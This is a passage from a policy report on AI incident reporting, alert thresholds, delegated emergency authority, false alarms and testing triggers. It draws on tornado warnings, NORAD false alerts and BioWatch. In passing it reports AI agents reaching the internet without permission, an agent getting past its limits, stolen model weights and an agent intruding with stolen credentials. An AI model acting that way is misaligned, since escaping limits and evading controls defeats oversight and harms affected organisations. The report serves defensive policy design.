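Requiring confirmed harm before an incident is reported is the most direct cause of missed incidents. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before any harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and its result, as with stolen model weights. They also see an argument for making reports compulsory, because developers have most of the early evidence and the weakest incentive to share it.

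This account slightly overstates what California requires companies to report. The definition it quotes also counts property damage from stolen weights, but it comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The definition for company reports requires death or injury, so a developer could have no duty to report a theft that an employee has a protected right to disclose.

Rules also miss incidents when officials judge each one separately. A single fake image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while all the Grok images together would rate 4 or 5. California's law applies its catastrophe thresholds to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding related events together.

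Some legal terms are very hard to measure. Before a developer can report an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", it has to identify all those obligations, decide what would breach each one, and work out what a breach would look like in its data. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to measure, but a data breach that caused psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both.

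Finally, most rules are written for incidents that begin and end, but some harms continue at a low level across a very large population. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. If the presence of such harm is enough to set off a trigger, the trigger stays on permanently, and if it isn't, the harm goes unreported.

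### Grouping incidents and watching rates

Gomez and colleagues base their remedies on financial regulation. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and cyberattacks at financial firms, requires firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause. It also sets thresholds that firms can measure, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 10% of users, or disruption lasting over 24 hours.

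Suppose a fault in one AI model leaks the records of 4,000 customers at each of 30 companies. No single company would exceed a limit of 100,000 people, but the combined total would pass it at the 26th company. The leaks should be grouped here because together they harm 120,000 people, even though signs with a common cause should count only once as evidence.

A rule for grouping incidents has to define the cause narrowly and set a time limit, or officials could combine almost any two as "errors by AI". The test's fourth question is whether incidents share a technical fault, a model capability or a context, with a different time window for each. Somebody also has to receive reports from all 30 companies, including those too small to count on their own.

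Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they watch for losses above an agreed tolerance. An AI company could treat continuous harm similarly, by reporting an abnormal change in how often it occurs.

For instance, a company might check a million users a week and normally find 700 who show signs of a crisis. If cases are independent, the weekly count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √700, or 26. An alert set three standard deviations above normal would go off at about 780 cases, an increase of 11%, and chance alone would trigger it in roughly one week in 700. With only 10,000 users, the company would expect 7 cases, and the number would have to double to trigger the alert. Real counts also vary with holidays and news events, so the company should base its limit on how much past counts varied.

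A rate-based alert has two weaknesses. If the amount of harm was already far too high when monitoring began, the alert won't go off unless it rises further. The alert can also miss slow growth. A rate that rises by 1% a week grows by about two-thirds in a year, but a company that compares each week only with the previous month would rarely notice anything abnormal. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest reporting sustained increases and rates that cross fixed limits, as well as sudden jumps.

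Companies don't yet publish the figures regulators would need to set a tolerance. OpenAI counts signs of psychosis and similar conditions, while Anthropic has measured how often its chatbot might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. These categories only partly overlap, and both companies have published occasional studies instead of continuous figures. Regulators would first have to agree on definitions and collect data for some time, and until they set a tolerance, each company decides for itself what is normal.

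### Who decides what happens next

A report protects people only if someone acts on it, and neither California's law nor New York's requires protective action in response to one. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each company's report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. New York's office may share reports with other agencies.

An automatic rule would fix the action in advance. It is fast, and nobody can delay it by asking for more evidence, but it also applies in situations its designers never imagined. Officials who decide case by case can take account of the unexpected, but they may not act in time when the evidence is vague, as happened before the attacks of 1973 and 2001.

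Requiring more people to approve an action prevents more mistaken actions but also blocks more justified ones. Suppose an action needs four approvals, and each person would approve a justified action 80% of the time and an unjustified one 20% of the time. If they judge independently, all four would approve only 41% of justified actions (0.8^4) and fewer than 0.2% of unjustified ones (0.2^4). A long chain of approval therefore suits sanctions or military force, where a mistake could be disastrous. It suits warnings and short pauses less well, because it would block more than half of the justified ones.

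Delegating authority in advance keeps human judgement without requiring a chain of approvals. A law or plan names an official, lists the actions they may take, and specifies what evidence is enough. The official still has to judge whether the evidence is there, but doesn't have to wait for a minister's permission. A superior can cancel the action afterwards. The authority should cover only actions that are easy to reverse, and should last for a limited time, so that senior officials have to make the decision themselves if the emergency continues.

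### China's emergency-response framework

China has a national system for planning emergency responses. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025, a new national plan listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases for monitoring and prevention. In September, the national standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

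Zhang and colleagues found that the early phases were underdeveloped for catastrophic risks, because China's AI rules mainly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They propose that Chinese regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and adopt safety frameworks like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The analyst Holden Karnofsky called the promises in such frameworks "if-then commitments" and argued that these let people prepare without first agreeing on whether a catastrophe is imminent.

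A voluntary Chinese framework, proposed in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, already has this structure. Its "yellow lines" call for stronger protection and closer oversight, and its "red lines" can lead to limits on developing or releasing a model.

Chinese regulators have also acted on possible harm. In early 2026, they restricted the use of an AI agent called OpenClaw in state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns, after it had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. China's cyber emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. But a government can restrict software in its own offices much more easily than it can stop a private company's training run.

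It is unclear how well the system would work in a serious AI emergency. The TC260 guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk tests. Western companies have also broken voluntary commitments, and Zhang and colleagues see Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause as a reason to put such commitments into law.

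### A poor clause and a better one

Both clauses below are invented illustrations, not proposals from any legislature, and their numbers are placeholders.

**Illustration of a poor clause**

> A developer shall notify the Authority within 15 days if its model has caused serious harm to the public. The Authority may take appropriate measures if a threat is credible and imminent.

**Illustration of a better clause**

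> 1. A developer shall notify the Authority within 24 hours of learning facts that give reason to suspect any of the following, whether or not anyone has been harmed and whether or not the cause is known:
>    - (a) a person or AI system has copied a model's weights without authorisation;
>    - (b) a model has reached the internet or another network that the developer meant to keep it off;
>    - (c) incidents with the same suspected cause have together affected more than 10,000 people in 90 days;
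>    - (d) the rate of a listed harm has risen above the limit set by the Authority.
> 2. The first notice need only give the date, the model and any systems that may be affected. It is not an admission of fault.
> 3. After a notice under (a) or (b), the duty officer shall warn organisations that may be affected within four hours, and may order the developer to pause the activity for up to 72 hours without further approval.
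> 4. The order ends after 72 hours unless the Authority's director renews it and gives written reasons.

The better clause replaces "has caused serious harm" with events that a developer can observe on its own systems. A reason to suspect one of these events is enough to trigger a report, so the developer can't wait to finish its investigation. Item (b) describes what happened and avoids the term "loss of control", which experts define differently. Items (c) and (d) add grouping and a rate-based alert.

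A 24-hour deadline is realistic because the first notice is short. A root-cause analysis can take weeks, but the Authority doesn't need one to warn a possible victim. The poor clause also lets the Authority act but doesn't say who should. The better clause gives the duty officer one compulsory task, which is a small burden, and one optional power with a time limit. It drops the words "credible and imminent" because neither a warning nor a three-day pause needs that much evidence.

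Under item (b), OpenAI would have had to notify the Authority in late May 2026, when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. That was about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The duty officer could then have ordered a pause. But OpenAI did not respond effectively to the team's information, and a legal duty to report would have helped only if someone on that team had known about the duty and felt free to report.

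The better clause would also produce many more notices, most of them about harmless events. An Authority with two employees would soon fall behind, so a legislature that adopts such a clause has to pay for enough staff to read the notices. Item (d) would have to wait until developers measure the same harms in the same way.

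## Handling false alarms, standing down and testing the trigger

Any trigger with a low threshold, such as a duty to report suspicions, produces many false alarms. The simplest form of the cost-loss rule includes only the immediate harm from a false alarm. It leaves out the later harm if people stop responding to alarms, and researchers disagree about how large that harm is. Most of the evidence comes from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false.

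### Do people stop responding?

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas by false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Longer notice reduced casualties by a similar amount. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms.

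Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe what people did when they heard a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 storms or warnings. Their results imply that when a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. However, only 11% of the households they tried took part. Those people also hardly seemed to notice false alarms, since about 65% rated them as very rare although most areas had a ratio above 50%. False alarms are unlikely to discourage people who don't notice them, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

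*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's real false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents said they had taken action. On average, people guessed that 39% of warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. After a false alarm they mostly felt relieved, and 58% expected to be more likely to follow the next warning. But 44% expected to be more critical of it, and people are not always good at predicting their own behaviour. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and this limited variation made an effect harder to detect.

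A study of air-raid alerts in Ukraine suggests that the time people spend under alert can affect their response more than the alerts' accuracy does. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study more than 3,000 alerts. People moved quickly towards safety in the first months of the war but much less by the summer of 2022. The response was weakest where people had recently spent the most time under alert, and neither false alerts nor a switch to sheltering at home explained the decline. The study estimated that the response to alerts prevented 35% to 45% of potential civilian casualties, and that a sustained response would have prevented another 8% to 15% of those in the later months.

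The evidence supports keeping alerts short and sending them only to people who can use them, but it doesn't support a single figure for how much each false alarm weakens later responses. An employee who reads hundreds of flagged conversations a day is probably more like a Ukrainian civilian under daily alerts than a Tennessee resident who hears a few tornado warnings a year. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021) also notes that members of the public who no longer trust emergency alerts can turn many of them off on their phones.

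False alarms also take up time. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, which the study valued at $2.7 billion. Forecasters at the time warned whole counties. They now warn only the area in a storm's likely path, which reduces the time people spend under warnings without requiring stronger evidence.

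Raising the threshold, the more obvious remedy for false alarms, also increases misses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that after American forecasters raised theirs, they issued fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover.

### The colour-coded terrorism alert

In March 2002, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism, from green (low) to red (severe). Over the next nine years, the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Officials raised it to orange several times, usually without telling the public what to do differently. The FBI's request to police forces for "extreme vigilance" in July 2001 had the same problem.

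The Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded alerts in April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System. It had two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and about to happen. Each alert had to include an end date, a summary of the threat and steps people could take.

This ended the permanent warning, but the department then issued no alerts for more than four years. During that time, bombers attacked the Boston Marathon in 2013, and two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The secretary of homeland security, Jeh Johnson, said the department had never used the system because the threshold for an alert was so high. Two weeks after San Bernardino, he added a "bulletin", which could describe a general danger without any specific threat.

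An alert might not have stopped either attack, so the attacks are weak evidence that the high threshold for alerts led to deaths. But the 2011 reform combined two separate changes. The colour-coded warnings had failed because they came without instructions or an end date, and the new alerts included both. The reform also required more specific information before the department issued an alert, a requirement it partly reversed when it introduced bulletins.

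### The nuclear warning errors of 1979 and 1980

The American missile warning system produced far more alarms than the terrorism scale but handled most of them without any public disruption. Its satellites looked for the heat of a missile launch, which other events can resemble. When something unusual appeared, officers at four command posts held a conference. If they couldn't rule out a threat, they brought in more senior people. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted the conferences for the Senate:

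| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

One of the four threat assessments took place on 9 November 1979, when simulated data got into the live computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. Its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone the president when he learned that the warning was false. Officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and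 found no missiles.

Another false alarm came at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, while his staff telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing.

Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed no launch, the pattern of missiles made no sense as an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The satellites detect heat and the radars track solid objects, so the same natural event is unlikely to fool both. The command posts also received some sensor data that bypassed NORAD's computers, and those data revealed the error.

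The cause was a faulty chip. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD later switched to a line check that contained no missile numbers. In any alarm system, routine status messages should be different enough from real alerts that a small error can't turn one into the other.

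Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly. But they noticed "an air of confusion" after officers recognised the error, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began during the confusion. Checking an alarm takes attention away from other threats, so a designer should name someone to keep watching for them.

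### BioWatch

BioWatch is a network of air samplers in more than 30 cities, which the US government began installing in 2003 to detect biological attacks. Staff collect the filters, and laboratories test them for the DNA of dangerous microbes. By the end of 2014, the system had reported 149 positive results, and congressional auditors found that none came from an attack. Many came from harmless, naturally occurring relatives of the bacterium that causes tularaemia (rabbit fever). One of the false alarms came during the 2008 Democratic National Convention in Denver.

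Health officials never ordered a mass evacuation or handed out emergency medicine because of a positive BioWatch result. Instead, they took more samples and asked hospitals about unusual illness. This avoided overreaction, but it also undermined the system's purpose of letting doctors treat people before they fell ill. If officials wait for patients to confirm a result, the samplers provide little early warning. BioWatch had no second source that was both independent and fast enough, whereas the nuclear command posts could check another sensor within minutes.

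Homeland Security officials objected to the term "false alarm" because the samplers had detected real microbial DNA. The public also disagrees about the term. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define it, 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong, and 35% described a warning that nobody had good reason to give. An AI company should record these two kinds separately because they need different remedies. A classifier that flags a novelist's detailed questions about poison may be working as designed but need a better indicator, while one that flags a soup recipe needs repair.

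### Confirmation, cheap first steps and honest messages

Requiring a second source reduces false alarms but increases misses. In a hypothetical example, two detectors each catch 90% of real threats and wrongly flag 1% of harmless cases, and their errors are independent. The company can act when either detector raises an alarm, or only when both do.

| Rule | Real threats caught | Harmless cases flagged |
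|---|---|---|
| Either detector | 99% | 2% |
| One detector alone | 90% | 1% |
| Both detectors | 81% | 0.01% |

The company should use the first rule for a step it can easily reverse, such as reading an account's recent messages. It should use the last rule for an action it can't undo, provided the second source can report in time. Strategic Air Command did much the same in June 1980, when crews started their engines on a warning from one source but stayed on the ground. Even so, it later told duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

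As with weak indicators, the benefit of a second source disappears if both sources make the same mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same conversations will tend to wrongly flag the same novelist, so payment records would make a better second source.

A message that states how uncertain the threat is can help people choose their own response. For *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (2023), Ugarov surveyed more than 1,000 Americans about tornado warnings that would give a probability instead of a yes or no. With such warnings, people who lose a lot by stopping work could wait for a higher probability, while others could take shelter earlier. About 60% of those who answered by post said they would take some protective action at a 20% chance of a tornado nearby, even if only looking for more information. Ugarov estimated that these warnings would reduce deaths and save society $76 million to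 $139 million a year. The estimate depends on what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do in a real warning.

For an AI incident, a warning to other companies might read like this invented example:

> An AI agent has used stolen credentials to enter two software companies' systems. We do not know who is running it or whether it has reached other companies. Please replace the credentials listed below today and keep your access logs. We will send an update by noon tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

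A less specific message can also make up for a missed alarm. *Tornadoes Without Warning* (Ellis, Corey and colleagues, 2026) examines a tornado that struck Knox County, Tennessee, in August 2023. Forecasters had issued no tornado warning, but they had already told residents that conditions could produce a tornado.

### Ending a measure

Restrictions often last longer than the evidence for them. An official who lifts one shortly before an attack will probably face an inquiry, whereas keeping it for another year places a small burden on many people and attracts less attention. In August 2006, the United States raised the alert for air travel after British police arrested people who were planning to blow up airliners. It then kept the alert for flights at orange until it abolished the colour-coded system almost five years later.

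Other measures end too early, usually because the people they burden also have the power to lift them. For example, OpenAI restarted its hacking test in July 2026 without addressing the agents' behaviour.

A quiet period can mislead people. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that someone is planning an attack, and that a measure is worth keeping while that chance is above 5%. If an attacker had a 25% chance of acting in any given week, the probability of a planned attack would fall below 5% after 6 quiet weeks. If the attacker were more patient and had only a 5% chance, it would take 31 weeks. Reports of an imminent al-Qaeda attack stopped at the end of July 2001, about six weeks before the September 11 attacks. To decide what a quiet month means, the designer therefore has to estimate how long an attacker might wait.

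An expiry date forces someone to look at the evidence again. Whoever wants to extend the measure should have to give written reasons, ideally to a person who did not impose it. A date alone isn't enough, because officials can renew a measure out of habit. The bulletins that Johnson introduced expired after about six months, but the department kept replacing them for more than two years. Requiring a more senior person's approval for each renewal would make routine extensions harder.

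The designer should also write down at the start what evidence would end the measure early. For a paused training run, the conditions might be that:

- staff know how the agent got past its limits;
- someone who did not build the repair has tried to get around it and failed;
- a short, closely watched run shows no repeat.

OpenAI paused training in September 2026 and made resuming conditional on confidence in additional safeguards. It didn't specify a test for that confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has met the condition.

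Expiry dates don't suit every measure. A model that can help a novice make a weapon will be just as capable in six months, so its safeguards should stay until new evidence shows they are unnecessary. But a suspended user should get the account back if the company finds no evidence of misuse within a fixed time.

Switching measures on and off too often also causes problems. In *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, people in the United Kingdom said constant changes to the COVID-19 rules had left them confused and tired. A company can reduce this problem by setting the risk level for lifting a measure somewhat below the one for starting it. For example, it could tighten controls when the estimated risk reaches 5% and relax them only when it falls below 3%.

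It also helps to stand down in stages. On 3 June 1980, the bomber crews first turned off their engines but stayed in their aircraft, and returned to barracks only after the conferences had ended. Another part of the stand-down went wrong. The duty officer at the Pentagon had called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but such a conference automatically led a command aircraft in the Pacific to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. Every automatic step needs a matching order that cancels it, and staff need a way to announce that there is no threat without setting off the response to one.

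### A testing routine

Developers need to test a trigger before a real attack, and they can start by replaying past cases. Assessors receive the evidence in the order it arrived, with names and later discoveries removed, and decide what to do at each point before they see more. The material should include periods when nothing happened, or a rule that always raises an alarm will get a perfect score. Some cases should also stay hidden from whoever writes the rule, because a rule written after the Hugging Face attack will naturally catch that attack. Replaying famous cases can still expose gaps, as the ten-incident stress test of international reporting criteria did.

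Exercises test whether people can carry out the rule. An unannounced call at 3 a.m. shows whether the duty officer answers, knows which runs they may pause and can reach someone who can pause them. Some exercises should be false alarms, so staff practise standing down too.

An AI company could test its system while it is in use by planting invented conversations among the real ones and checking whether its classifiers and reviewers catch them. This would also show if someone had turned off a filter by mistake. A daily test message could have revealed much sooner that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for its contractors.

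NORAD's experience shows how such tests can go wrong. Test data caused the alarm of November 1979. On 6 June 1980, engineers trying to reproduce a fault from three days earlier set off another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), written for President Carter, says that NORAD had already installed a program to recognise a repeat, but it didn't identify the error immediately. In testimony to Congress, the congressional auditor GAO (1985) attributed the false warnings to a faulty chip and lax test procedures. A planted conversation should therefore carry a label that reviewers can't see but that blocks any report to the police. Engineers should try to reproduce a serious fault on a separate copy of the system.

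After each test or real alarm, staff should record whether the result was a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct decision not to act. They should record planted tests separately from real cases, because the tests may be easier to recognise. They should also record how long the alert, the decision and the shutdown each took, because the remedies differ: better monitoring for a slow alert, clearer authority for a slow decision and an engineer for a slow shutdown. Most of OpenAI's 22-day delay in stopping its hacking test came from slow decision-making.

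Serious false alarms deserve a full investigation even when nobody is hurt. After the alarm of November 1979, NORAD (1980) set up a review board similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, and it spent four months on testing and analysis.

### Why the miss rate stays uncertain

A company soon learns how many false alarms its trigger produces, because staff examine every alarm. It learns much less about the misuse its trigger fails to catch, because most of that misuse is never discovered and major attacks are too rare to provide many cases.

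Suppose a trigger has caught all 10 of the real threats that the company knows about. Like GPT-5.3-Codex's ten failed attempts at a simulated attack, so few cases leave a wide margin of error. A trigger with a miss rate of m has a (1 − m)^10 chance of catching all 10, which is still 5% when m is about 26%. At 95% confidence, 26% is therefore the upper limit, and one miss in the 10 would raise it to about 39%. With no misses, the limit falls slowly as cases accumulate:

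| Cases with no misses | Highest miss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A company can easily plant 299 test conversations, but they will resemble the attacks that its own staff can imagine. If all 299 involve a novice asking about a known poison, the company learns almost nothing about whether its trigger would catch a state laboratory that calls its work vaccine research. Outside experts can write some of the tests, and staff can add new ones after each real case or near miss. The company probably knows about the 10 known threats because its trigger caught them, so they are a biased test too. Cases first discovered by someone else, such as the police or another company, are a fairer test, and the company should count them separately.
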